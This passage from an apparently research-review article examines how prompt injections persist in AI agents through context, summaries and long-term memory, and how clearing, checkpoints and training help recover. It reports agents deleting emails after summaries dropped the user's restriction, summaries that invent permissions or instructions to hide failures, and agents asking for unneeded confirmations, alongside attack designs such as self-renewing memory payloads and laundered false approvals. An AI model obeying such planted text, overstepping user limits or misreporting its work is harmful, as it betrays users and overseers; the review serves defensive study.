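The method assumes that the short-context choice is better, which could be wrong after an injection. If the recent rounds contain the payload and the older ones contain the user's warning not to send documents outside the company, the long-context choice is the safe one.

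### Clearing the history after a wrong turn

*MOON* (2026) measures the effect of clearing an agent's context at the moment it goes wrong. It tests four models that guide a simulated robot through buildings by following written directions. The models see camera images, and their history is mostly earlier images. The researchers counted a robot as off route once it was more than two meters from the correct path. They ran each model twice from the same position, once with its history and once with only the directions and the current image.

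| Where the second run began | Reached the goal, history kept | Reached the goal, history cleared |
|---|---|---|
| On the correct route | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| Just after leaving the route | 13.7% | 28.6% |
| At least ten steps after leaving it | 13.1% | 26.3% |

Clearing the history doubled the success rate after a wrong turn but seriously hurt performance when nothing had gone wrong. The models' next moves after a robot stepped forward off the route help explain the benefit. A program that knew the shortest path continued without turning in only 1.9 percent of these cases, while the models did so in 48.1 percent with their history and 10.9 percent without it. *MOON* calls this tendency to keep going behavioral inertia.

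The control experiments count against the explanation that the models were imitating their own wrong moves. At the later starting points, deleting only the images from after the wrong turn raised the success rate from 13.1 to just 16.3 percent. The researchers also altered the history while keeping its length. The table shows how far the success rate with each altered version fell below the rate after clearing.

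| History shown to the model | Success lost compared with clearing |
|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 points |
| Original in shuffled order | 13.0 points |
| History from another building | 12.5 points |
| Repeated copies of the current image | 8.7 points |
| Visual noise | 7.7 points |

Most of the harm therefore came from the length of the history rather than its content. *MOON* suggests that the models learned to depend on the history from expert demonstrations, where its features reliably predicted the expert's next action. The models kept relying on those features after leaving the route.

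This complicates the causal claim about injected goals. If an agent stopped forwarding invoices after its history was deleted, the earlier forwards may not have been the cause. The invoice experiment therefore replaces deleted steps with harmless ones of similar length. In the maze, the content of the history did matter, because good and bad histories of equal length led to very different results. Text agents that copy their replies and navigation models that fail to turn may have different problems.

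Clearing the context while an agent is still on route does so much harm that timing matters. The researchers trained a detector to recognize when a fifth model had left the route. This model normally reached its goal in 63.8 percent of runs. Clearing at the detector's alarms raised that to 65.6 percent, while the same number of clearings at random moments lowered it to 58.2 percent. Clearing with perfect detection would have raised it to 69.0 percent. The full MOON system reached the same figure despite imperfect detection by handing control to a model trained for recovery after each alarm. The detector raised an alarm in 56.3 percent of the runs that would have failed and in 13.0 percent of those that would have succeeded. A developer who cleared an agent's context at every suspected injection would face the same trade-off between catching failing runs and disrupting successful ones.

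### User restrictions that summaries leave out

Summarizing is meant to lose less information than clearing, but summaries tend to keep the task and drop the rules for doing it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction*, after reports that an agent had deleted emails. They had GPT-OSS-120B review a mailbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, they replaced it with a summary and sent a scripted message that told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions.

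In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterward, it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the restriction. Repeating the restriction in the next message cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13. The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the scripted message, so they are not fully independent.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the cause more directly by editing summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the relevant rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. Across seven models and nine tasks, no agent broke a rule that was still in its context in full, but agents broke rules in 30 percent of runs after summarization. The violation rate rose with repeated summarization, reaching 78 percent after four rounds. Chen's summaries were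 deliberately short, and longer ones retained the rules more often.

The losses mainly affected rules that appear only in the context, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Violations of such rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as protecting passwords. A ban on outside email might have stopped the invoice agent from forwarding invoices. If a summary dropped both the attacker's email and the ban, the agent would no longer have a reason to forward more invoices, but it would also be less equipped to refuse the next injection.

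More capable models lose rules too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied long programming tasks that came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Scores mostly did not reflect this loss. For the two models with million-token context windows, starting summarization at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, was less robust, and its score on a research task fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when summaries came more often.

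Salle and colleagues explain that a coding agent can recover most forgotten facts by rereading its files, but it can't recover a rule stated only in the conversation. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

Keeping the rules outside the summary largely solves this problem. Ordinary summarizers preserved only 17 percent of the restrictions that Wang and colleagues planted in long conversations. A separate program that extracted the restrictions and attached them to each summary preserved more than 90 percent. Chen's version reinserts the rules' original wording, about 47 tokens, after every summary, and it reduced violations to zero in the main tests. However, a planted message disguised as an operator update still led agents to break the protected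 rules in 17 percent of runs. Labeling the rules as impossible to override lowered this only to 10 percent.

### Planted text and false permissions in summaries

Summarization can also give an injected instruction more authority than it had. In *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026), Dabirsiaghi, who works at the security company Pixee, tested the summarizing components of nine open-source coding agents on conversations containing planted text that falsely presented an approval as the user's. Five of the agents merge user messages and tool results into one block of text before summarizing. Their summaries attributed the false approval to the user in 87 to 100 percent of tests. The other four agents keep the source of each message in a separate field, and none of their summaries attributed the approval to the user. Those summaries often included the planted text, but as something the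 agent had read in a document.

Agents acted on the false approval in nearly all short test conversations and in about 20 to 40 percent of those that filled the context window. In a live test of one product, they acted on it about half the time, and never in matching runs without the planted text. The agents did not need a record of earlier obedience to do this. If the invoice agent used such a summarizer, deleting the original email might achieve little, because the summary could still contain the payload, attributed to the user.

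Telling the summarizer to ignore injections stopped only 13 to 25 percent of these cases. Comparing every statement attributed to the user with the user's actual messages caught 77 percent but wrongly downgraded 2 percent of legitimate content.

Models sometimes write false permissions into summaries even when there is no attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small open-weight models simulated office and coding tasks, with a separate list of what each task permitted. On new tasks, between 0.1 and 1.3 percent of summaries, depending on the model, included a permission that didn't exist. Many of these presented an approval as valid after the person who gave it had withdrawn it.

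Chu then restarted each run from the point of the summary, either keeping the false sentences or replacing them with neutral filler. Removing false permissions cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu decided on the first of these analyses after seeing the data. A test of invented restrictions, which was planned in advance, found no significant effect. The agents asked for unnecessary confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the filler.

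OpenAI has seen similar behavior in training. Chu cites OpenAI's report of a model that continued from a summary and obeyed restrictions it had invented earlier. Other summaries contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such content in 2.15 percent of one model's training summaries and 0.27 percent of another's.

A summary of the invoice run might similarly list "forward each invoice to the outside address" as a normal part of the job. The agent would then read the injected goal as its own plan. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) tests a related danger, without a summarizer, by inserting malicious steps directly into a web agent's plan. The agent had some resistance to crude insertions but was vulnerable to steps that its own planner might plausibly have written. Chu and Dabirsiaghi didn't start from runs in which an agent had already obeyed an injection,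 so it remains unknown how often a summary would lead such an agent to keep obeying it.

Summaries may make ordinary guesses look too certain as well. Wan and colleagues tested a research agent on hard web-search questions. When the agent kept only summaries after each clearing, it answered before its step limit in 63.7 percent of cases, and 37.4 percent of those answers were correct. When it also kept six recent rounds, it answered early in 30.8 percent of cases but was right 63.3 percent of the time. The researchers examined 15 failed runs and found that two thirds of the summaries stated uncertain findings as facts. An agent unsure whether the user wanted the invoices forwarded might lose that doubt in the same way.

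### Keeping outside text away from the main agent

Isolation is meant to prevent the first hijacked step, so there would be no record of it to clear. Wen and colleagues built AgentSys around this kind of isolation. In the invoice run, the model call that reads the messages would have no access to the mail-sending tool, and there would be no field for passing on the instruction to forward everything.

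The separation protects an agent only from text that arrives by the routes it covers. *ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two related defenses against attacks that bypass ordinary tool results. ACE makes its plan from trusted text only and checks where information flows. Tool Result Parsing has a model extract only the data that the agent needs. When an attacker changed a tool's description after the user had approved it, ACE prevented the leak in all ten trials, but Tool Result Parsing allowed it in eight. When the attacker restored an outdated copy of the agent's saved instructions, both defenses failed every time. These results show that an agent can still take in harmful text by routes other than ordinary tool results, but they don't measure how well isolation handles a poisoned email.

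A separate reader can also be fooled. If one of the fields it fills in is "reply address", an attacker may get a false address into that field without the main agent ever seeing the surrounding message.

Isolation keeps the main agent from seeing anything it didn't request. A genuine note saying that an invoice is a duplicate would be lost along with the injected instructions. Some tasks also depend on instructions in outside text, as when a user asks an agent to carry out the steps in a document. For these tasks, the reader has to return the steps as well as facts, which again lets outside instructions reach the main agent.

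### Returning to a checkpoint

Jin and colleagues also tested recovery after an injection had entered the transcript. Their system, ElephantAgent, saves the agent's tool descriptions, standing instructions, transcript and notes after every completed user request. It records a digital fingerprint of each saved state on separate protected machines, so an attacker who controls the agent's computer can't pass off an altered or outdated copy as the latest one.

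In the trials, a coding agent read a package's release notice. An attacker had added a request to the notice, telling the agent to include its current work in its next query. Without the protection, the planted text remained in the agent's saved state in all ten trials. With it, a second model, GPT-6 Astra, read the recorded history and correctly identified the third of five recorded states as the first to contain the planted text, in all ten trials. The system then returned the agent to the second state, which took about 1.8 seconds. GPT-6 Astra raised no alarm in ten clean sessions.

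All ten recoveries succeeded, meaning the restored state no longer contained the planted text. Jin and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent had been obeying that text or how the agent behaved after recovery. In terms of the invoice experiment, they created the condition with neither payload nor record but didn't measure the forwarding rate, $r_{00}$. Restoring a checkpoint can therefore remove both possible causes of persistence, but the results don't show which one mattered.

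How much work is lost depends on how soon someone notices the attack. These recoveries discarded three recorded states. During a long run, a recovery might discard hours of legitimate work, which the user would have to approve or repeat. Restoring an older state can also bring back rules that the user has since changed.

The source of the text also remains, so an invoice agent that returns to step 3 will probably open the same email again. In one version of Jin and colleagues' test, the attacker had altered a local file. Recovery again removed the planted text from the agent's state in all ten trials, but the checkpoint does not restore the file. The checkpoint also has to cover the agent's long-term memory.

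Changing the transcript also can't recall an invoice the agent has already sent, or undo a payment, a file deletion or a new mail-forwarding rule. In its review of defenses, *Agents of Chaos* distinguishes repairing an agent's state from responding to an incident, such as by revoking access and notifying those affected. That response requires an accurate list of what the agent did. The restored invoice agent can't supply one because its transcript no longer shows that it forwarded anything, so someone has to keep the deleted record where the agent won't reread it.

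## Injected instructions saved in long-term memory

Restoring an earlier transcript doesn't remove an injected instruction that the agent has already saved outside the transcript. Many agents have long-term memory, made up of notes, preferences and project files that outlast a session (one conversation or run with its own transcript). When a new session starts, the program around the model loads some of this material into the context. A rule that the invoice agent had saved would come back this way even after the user cleared the transcript.

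### Four stages between an injection and a later hijacked step

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) divides what agents save into instructions (such as rules of behavior), memory (such as lasting facts and session logs), and configuration (such as settings and scheduled tasks). An agent needs permission to change at least some of these files to do its job, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can use the same permission.

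Agents read some saved files at the start of every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads CLAUDE.md this way, and Codex reads AGENTS.md. Other notes enter the context only if the agent opens them or a search retrieves them.

To cause a hijacked step in a later session, an injected instruction has to pass through four stages: exposure, saving, reloading and acting. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured these stages in 486 test cases about online shopping, travel and finance. In the first session, an agent received the attacker's request and could save it. The researchers then discarded the transcript, kept the saved files and gave the agent an ordinary task. The chance that an agent exposed to the request later acts on it is

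$$P(\text{save} \mid \text{exposed}) \times P(\text{reload} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{reloaded}).$$

Averaged over five models, the three rates were 77.4, 86.3 and 64.6 percent, and 41.9 percent of the attacks succeeded overall. Models tended to fail at different stages. In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 saved only 37 percent of the requests but acted on every one it reloaded. Llama 3.1 8B saved 96 percent and acted on 40 percent of those it reloaded. The overall attack success rates were fairly close, at 35 percent for GLM-5.1 and 28 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

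Saved instructions always returned to the agent's context when they were in files that load automatically, but only about half the time when they depended on a search. Attacks meant to plant a false fact succeeded in 74 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for those meant to change the agent's actions and 7 percent for those meant to change its preferences. An attacker might therefore succeed more often with a false note that the accounts department has a new address than with an order to forward invoices.

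### How often agents save what they read

*Bad Memory* reports that it was hard to get agents to save an attacker's instructions. In informal trials, text from outside sources rarely led agents to overwrite their own memory files, though the paper gives no rate. This is somewhat reassuring, because the paper's workspace encouraged agents to save anything useful without asking permission.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. In one example, an imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient of a reimbursement in future expense summaries. The researchers checked whether the agent had saved this rule, then removed the note and asked for a routine summary in a new session. The table covers attacks hidden in outside content, with 576 exposures for each combination of agent and model.

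| Agent and model | Saved the rule | Acted on it, if saved | Saved it and acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5 | 83% | 75% | 63% |
| OpenClaw with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 76% | 57% |
| Claude Code with GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 57% |
| Claude Code with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 59% | 49% |

The difference from *Bad Memory* probably comes from the task. Wang and colleagues explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and repeated the request once if it hadn't saved the rule. Their rates therefore apply when a user unknowingly approves the attacker's rule. An agent that comes across an instruction while summarizing invoices has much less reason to save it.

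Once an agent had saved an attacker's rule, it was hard to notice when the agent followed it. In 56 percent of later sessions, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and did nothing that an AI judge considered irregular.

In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues put the instruction in an image on a web page and passed only the agent's saved memory to the next session. Agents that had saved the instruction acted on it in 90 of 126 cases. Those that had not saved it made the attacker's choice in 6 of 114 cases, about the same rate as agents that had seen a clean image (6 of 240). The saved instruction is like a payload that is still in view in the invoice experiment, but without the record of earlier hijacked steps, so rereading the instruction is enough to make agents follow it at a high rate.

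Wang and colleagues also tested whether saved rules fade. They exposed Claude Code to a rule once, then tested the agent immediately and again after two and four sessions of unrelated work. The share of agents that acted on the rule fell from 35 to 30 percent with GPT-5 and from 25 to 20 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. By then, some agents no longer had the rule in memory. The agents had no occasion to follow the rule during the unrelated sessions, so this test measures how well the rule lasts without reinforcement. A test for strengthening would let some agents follow the rule in those sessions and compare them with agents that had no chance to.

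### Payloads already in memory files

For the main tests in *Bad Memory*, the researchers planted payloads directly in the files. A user can end up with such files by copying a ready-made configuration from a public website. The researchers built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. One payload was an instruction to write code that exposes the user's private login key, another to use an outdated software package with known security flaws, and a third to recommend a particular credit card.

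In single-session tests, Haiku 4.5 obeyed the three payloads 63 percent of the time on average, Opus 4.7 30 percent, GPT-5.2 23 percent and GPT-5.5 60 percent. The researchers then ran sequences of three sessions in which the agent could obey in the first and third, with unrelated work in between. Each cell below gives the obedience rates in the first and third sessions, followed by the share of sequences that ended with the payload still in memory. Each figure comes from ten sequences.

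| Model | Expose login key | Install outdated package | Recommend credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 60%, 100%, 100% | 80%, 10%, 100% | 10%, 0%, 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 70%, 90%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 40%, 20%, 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, 0%, 20% | 80%, 10%, 100% | 100%, 90%, 100% |

Opus 4.7 showed the clearest gap between storing an injected instruction and obeying it. It never exposed the login key, but it left the payload in the file every time. When it recognized the credit card rule as an injection, it usually ignored the rule and asked the user whether to delete it. Asking first protects the user's files, but it leaves the payload for later sessions, which may use a weaker model.

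GPT-5.2 deleted the login key payload in all ten sequences and sometimes replaced it with a rule against exposing secrets. But it did not recognize the package payload as malicious. In one case it moved that instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to install the package. An agent can therefore move an injected instruction to a more trusted place without carrying it out itself.

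The large drops for the outdated package are not evidence of recovery. In the third session, Haiku 4.5 saw that the package was already installed and didn't install it again. Opus 4.7 often reinstalled it anyway.

### When the agent renews the instruction itself

In the experiments so far, the saved instruction stays in memory until someone removes it. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied payloads that get the agent to help preserve them. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash as web agents, first on three rounds of tasks that led to a poisoned page and then on 20 rounds of unrelated tasks.

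One version of the agent had a sliding context window, so ordinary payloads dropped out as new text arrived. The researchers' payload included an instruction to revisit the attacker's page every round. Each visit added a new copy of the payload to the context, so it was present in every round.

The agent's obedience helps the payload persist here, since the payload would eventually drop out of the context if the agent stopped visiting the page. But the attacker designed this loop, and it doesn't depend on the agent imitating its own past behavior or on the injected goal strengthening. Suppose the context holds six rounds and the agent has an independent 50 percent chance of revisiting the page in each round. The chance that it misses any particular six rounds in a row is $0.5^6 \approx 1.6$ percent, so the payload could last a long time even if the agent never became more obedient.

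Another version of the agent searched a database of 3,000 memories for entries relevant to each task. After 300 rounds of exposure, the database held about 240 copies of the researchers' payload, compared with about 100 for ordinary payloads. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were malicious, even for unrelated tasks. More copies give a payload more chances to be retrieved, so an injected goal could strengthen if each hijacked step added another copy. In this test, however, the copies came from repeated visits during the exposure phase, so their growing number isn't evidence that following the injected instructions made the agent more likely to follow them again.

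Attacks succeeded much less often when the agent processed its history before saving it. The success rate was about 77 percent when it saved raw history, about 12 percent with written reflections, and between 3 and 15 percent with refined lessons. Yang and colleagues point out that even the lower rates leave a risk, because a malicious action that survives this processing can become a permanent rule.

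### Unrelated turns and verbal corrections

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably an agent keeps following a saved instruction. They gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of tools that did the same job, one labeled safe and the other risky. In a message in the user role, they asked the agent to save a lasting preference for the risky tool. They then restarted the agent with an empty transcript and gave it ordinary tasks.

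Agents chose the risky tool in 97 to 100 percent of cases when the malicious preference was in memory. They never chose it when memory was empty or held a preference for the safe tool. After more than 30 rounds of unrelated work, the rate was still 100 percent. This is strong evidence that the saved preference caused the choice and that its effect lasts.

In another test, the user corrected the agent after it had used the risky tool, saying that such tools might be unsafe and asking for the safe ones. Every agent later went back to the risky tool. The correction existed only in the conversation, while the original preference remained in storage and kept returning to the context.

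The relapse is easy to overinterpret because the agents' standing instructions told them to read the saved preference and follow it, which left them with conflicting requests that both appeared to come from the user. In a related test, removing one sentence that gave saved preferences priority over default guidelines lowered the rate of risky choices only slightly, to between 94 and 100 percent, but the prompt still gave agents a reason to trust their memory. During the correction test, the transcript still contained the agent's earlier uses of the risky tool. Xu and colleagues didn't repeat that test with the saved preference deleted, so their results can't separate the effect of the stored instruction from that of the transcript. The tests with an empty transcript do show that the stored instruction was enough by itself to produce risky choices.

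If the user told the invoice agent to "stop forwarding invoices", it might stop for the current task and start again the next day. The user would also have to remove the saved rule or replace it with the correction.

Having a model summarize the conversation before anything entered memory also helped. Agents saved the malicious preference in 61 to 64 percent of cases, down from 97 to 100 percent, but they still obeyed it every time it was saved. Storing system rules separately from user preferences, and telling the agent that the rules take priority, protected some agents much better than others. In one version of the software, risky choices fell from 100 to 8 percent for GPT-5 mini and from 97 to 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another version, Gemini's rate stayed at 100 percent.

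### Possible strengthening across sessions

Storage and rereading can explain nearly all of these results. The best candidate for strengthening is Haiku 4.5's response to the login key payload in *Bad Memory*, where obedience rose from 60 to 100 percent. In the first session, the agent wrote a program containing the malicious code. The paper attributes the rise to the agent finding that program in the project in the third session and becoming less suspicious of the instruction. This would be self-reinforcement through files, because the agent no longer had the earlier transcript. The explanation has some support, since when the first session had tested a different payload, Haiku 4.5 later obeyed the login key payload in only 60 or 30 percent of sequences, depending on which payload came first.

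But malicious code left in the project doesn't explain the increase well. Haiku 4.5 obeyed in six of the ten first sessions and all ten third sessions. The whole increase came from the four sequences in which it had not obeyed at first, where it had presumably left no malicious program to make the instruction look normal. Chance may also have played a part, because each rate comes from ten sequences and no other model's obedience to this payload rose. A clearer test would keep the saved instruction, remove the malicious code from the project, and measure whether obedience fell.

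Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the agent's record more directly. They ran a series of different tasks with the malicious preference in memory, either keeping the transcript from one task to the next or clearing it each time. Agents chose the risky tool in 97 to 100 percent of cases with the transcript and in 100 percent without it. This is close to comparing $r_{11}$ with $r_{10}$ in the invoice experiment. Keeping the transcript did not raise the rate, but it could not have, because agents already obeyed the saved instruction every time without it. An experiment with a weaker instruction, one that agents followed perhaps 30 percent of the time, could reveal an effect that this one would miss.

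Resistance may also carry over between sessions. In *Bad Memory*, Opus 4.7 installed the outdated package in 70 to 90 percent of first sessions, but never after a session that had tested the login key payload. GPT-5.5's rate fell from between 40 and 80 percent to zero. The researchers suggest that the blatant login key attack made both models more suspicious. Neither model could remember the earlier session, so the effect must have come from something in the files. GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote itself a safety rule after finding the login key payload. Opus 4.7 left that payload in place, so it may have read the obviously malicious instruction alongside the subtler one.

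### Restoring saved files

If an injected goal persists because of an instruction saved in the agent's files, restoring an earlier copy of those files should remove the goal. Chen and colleagues tested this on a Linux computer. They saved a copy of the agent's files, made one legitimate update, corrupted the files and then restored them. They kept some backups in storage that the agent's user account could change and others in protected storage.

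Both kinds of backup worked after ordinary corruption, but only the protected copy survived when the attack also destroyed every backup the agent could reach. A hijacked agent acts with its own normal permissions, so the attacker can update or delete any backup that the agent can. In further tests of eight attacks on different kinds of saved files, protected backups restored the exact original contents each time.

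The experimenters knew which copy was clean, but a user often won't. Monitoring helps only partly, because an agent's normal updates look much like an attack. A tool that checks files for changes flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but also 32 of 60 normal runs, including every one in which the agent updated its saved files. The methods with the fewest false alarms flagged only 3 normal runs, but they could assess just 23 of the attacks and caught 13 to 15 of those. In every attack examined, system logs listed the agent as the author of the change, just as they did for legitimate changes.

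Locking the files has a similar drawback. Three of the protections Chen and colleagues tested blocked all six attempted ways of altering a memory file, but also blocked approved updates. The researchers suggest treating each change to saved instructions as a separate decision, for example by sending it through a trusted program that the agent doesn't control.

Restoring an old copy, like restoring a transcript checkpoint, discards legitimate changes made since. In 236 normal runs, the agent typically changed one saved file per session, and the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 files depending on the type of work. Deleting only the attacker's rule would preserve those changes, but someone would have to find every copy. Haiku 4.5's malicious code was in an ordinary program file, so a backup of the agent's memory alone would not have covered it.

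## Training models to recover from their own bad steps

Deleting or restoring text doesn't change the model, so the next poisoned email can mislead it in the same way. Developers can instead let the model go wrong during training, or start it from a history that has already gone wrong, and reward it for returning to the right course.

Training can improve resistance, recovery or both. In the two-state model, better resistance lowers $h$, the chance per step that an agent on task becomes hijacked, and better recovery raises $r$, the chance per step that a hijacked agent returns to its task. With the earlier illustrative values of $h = 0.02$ and $r = 0.3$, the agent spends about 6 percent of a long run hijacked, and each hijacking lasts 3.3 steps on average. Cutting $h$ to 0.002 reduces that share to 0.7 percent, but each hijacking still lasts 3.3 steps on average. Raising $r$ to 0.9 instead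 reduces the share to about 2 percent and the average length to 1.1 steps. Only a higher $r$ makes an injected goal less persistent. Most benchmarks report only whether an attack succeeded, which provides little information about $r$.

### From DAgger to harmful reply openings

To counter exposure bias, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which adds the learner's own mistakes to its training data:

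1. An expert performs the task, and the learner trains to copy the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the program records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert states what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that performs best in a separate test.

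The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game with a floating track. A learner that only copied the expert kept falling off no matter how many laps it trained on, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the learner that only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free.

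For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be to let an attacker hijack it in a test environment, stop the agent after it forwards an invoice, and have an expert supply step 6.

Two papers from 2024 applied related ideas to language models. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues had a model answer a question twice and rewarded it for improving on its first answer. They used the model's own first answers because training on a fixed set of mistakes prepared it poorly for the ones it made itself. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that would normally refuse may comply if an attacker writes the start of a compliant reply for it. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then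 turn into refusals.

### Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, applied learning from failure to prompt injection. They started from correct expert runs on 402 user tasks and added injected instructions to 38 percent of the tool results, without changing the expert's actions. At each step they sampled three actions from the model they were about to train. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared these with the expert's action and wrote a short reflection restating the user's goal, identifying any injection, and explaining why the expert's action was better and what obeying the attacker might cause.

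In one example, the user asks the agent to save an article and check that it appears in a list of files. The list contains an injected order to create a folder where the computer's administrator keeps login keys. One sampled action was to create the folder, another was to ask the user whether to create it, and a third was to report the finished work but treat the order as still to be done. The reflection rejected all three in favor of reporting the results and ignoring the order.

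The model then trained to write the reflection and then the expert's action, given the run so far. Training minimized

$$-\log\bigl[P(\text{reflection}\mid\text{history})\times P(\text{action}\mid\text{history, reflection})\bigr],$$

so the model had to learn both the analysis and the action that follows from it. The table shows results on AgentDojo before and after training.

| Model | Attack success | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed under attack |
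|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% → 1.3% | 27.8% → 37.1% | 23.1% → 29.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% → 0.8% | 57.7% → 50.5% | 50.6% → 49.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% → 1.1% | 60.8% → 51.6% | 50.5% → 46.7% |

To resist attacks, the trained model needs to reason before it acts. With reasoning switched off, attack success against the trained Qwen3-8B rose from 1.1 to 14.3 percent.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure excessive refusal directly, but both Qwen models completed fewer ordinary tasks after training. An agent can also be too suspicious without refusing the user. *RAISED* (2026) notes that tool results may contain legitimate instructions, such as a request to enter a code sent to the user's inbox, and that an agent that ignores all of them will fail some tasks. On 60 unattacked tasks that required following such instructions, the trained Llama model completed six and the original completed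 seven. The same model trained instead with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defense that teaches it to ignore instructions in outside content, completed three. These numbers are too small to show whether the new training made the model overcautious.

This method teaches the model to resist an injected goal when it first encounters it. The sampled hijacked actions appear only in the reflection, as examples of what not to do. The model never carries them out, and every history in the training data contains only the expert's actions. Adapting the method to teach recovery would mean executing a hijacked action, adding its result to the history and asking the expert what to do next, as DAgger does.

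### FATE

In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) had a model learn from its own complete failed runs, without an expert to correct them. Their method, FATE, runs the model on a set of development tasks and collects the runs that fail, including those where the model obeys an injection, complies with a harmful request or refuses a legitimate one. For each failure, the same model receives the task, the failed run and an account of what went wrong, and writes eight corrected runs.

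Many of these corrections are poor, so FATE resets the test environment, runs each one from the beginning, and scores it on security, usefulness, avoidance of unnecessary refusal, and valid use of tools. It discards corrections that fall below a minimum on any of the last three scores. It also discards any correction that another one equals or beats on every score and beats on at least one. The model trains on the best of the rest, and then reinforcement learning rewards new corrections that score well. The process then repeats with the updated model's new failures.

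In one case, a user asked the agent to copy a flight's arrival time from an email into a travel note. The email also contained an instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepared to do so. In the selected correction, the agent reopened the email, copied the arrival time into the note and sent nothing.

After two rounds, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 70–81 percent to 47–54 percent across five models. The agents completed the user's task in 39–46 percent of attacked runs, up from 13–20 percent, and unnecessary refusals fell from 10–13 percent to 7–9 percent. Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests on another benchmark, AgentHarm, fell from 72 to 13 percent.

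Training Qwen3-8B directly on its failed runs slightly raised attack success, from 81 to 83 percent. Selecting corrections for security alone gave nearly the same attack success as the full method (55 versus 54 percent), but the agent completed only 29 percent of user tasks under attack, compared with 39 percent for the full method. The full method's scores for usefulness and refusal therefore kept the model from becoming safe mainly by completing fewer user tasks.

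These figures aren't enough to determine whether FATE works better than Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning. Both studies used AgentDojo, but attacks on Qwen3-8B before training succeeded 81 percent of the time in the FATE study and 17 percent in the Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning study. Even after FATE, the rate was still far above 17 percent, so the test conditions must have differed considerably.

FATE comes closer to recovery training because the model reads its own hijacked steps. But the prompt labels those steps as failures, a signal that a hijacked agent doesn't get during a run. The correction also restarts from a clean environment, before any harmful action. The model therefore learns how the run should have gone rather than what to do halfway through it, so for injections FATE mainly trains resistance.

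### Starting from flawed reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, trained models to recover from a bad start. They first gave four reasoning models the opening 200 words of a smaller, less safe model's reasoning about harmful requests. The average share of safe replies fell from 58 to 37 percent, as the models tended to follow the direction of the reasoning they were given.

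The RECAP training method sometimes deliberately starts a model's private reasoning with flawed text. For some harmful requests, this text is unsafe reasoning from another model. For some harmless requests, it is reasoning that leads toward an unnecessary refusal. The model writes the rest, and reinforcement learning rewards it for a good final reply. Updates apply only to tokens after the supplied text, so the training doesn't reinforce the flawed text itself.

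The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests, using a Llama 8B model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests after flawed reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe replies to jailbreaks, with no supplied reasoning | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
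| Helpful replies to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

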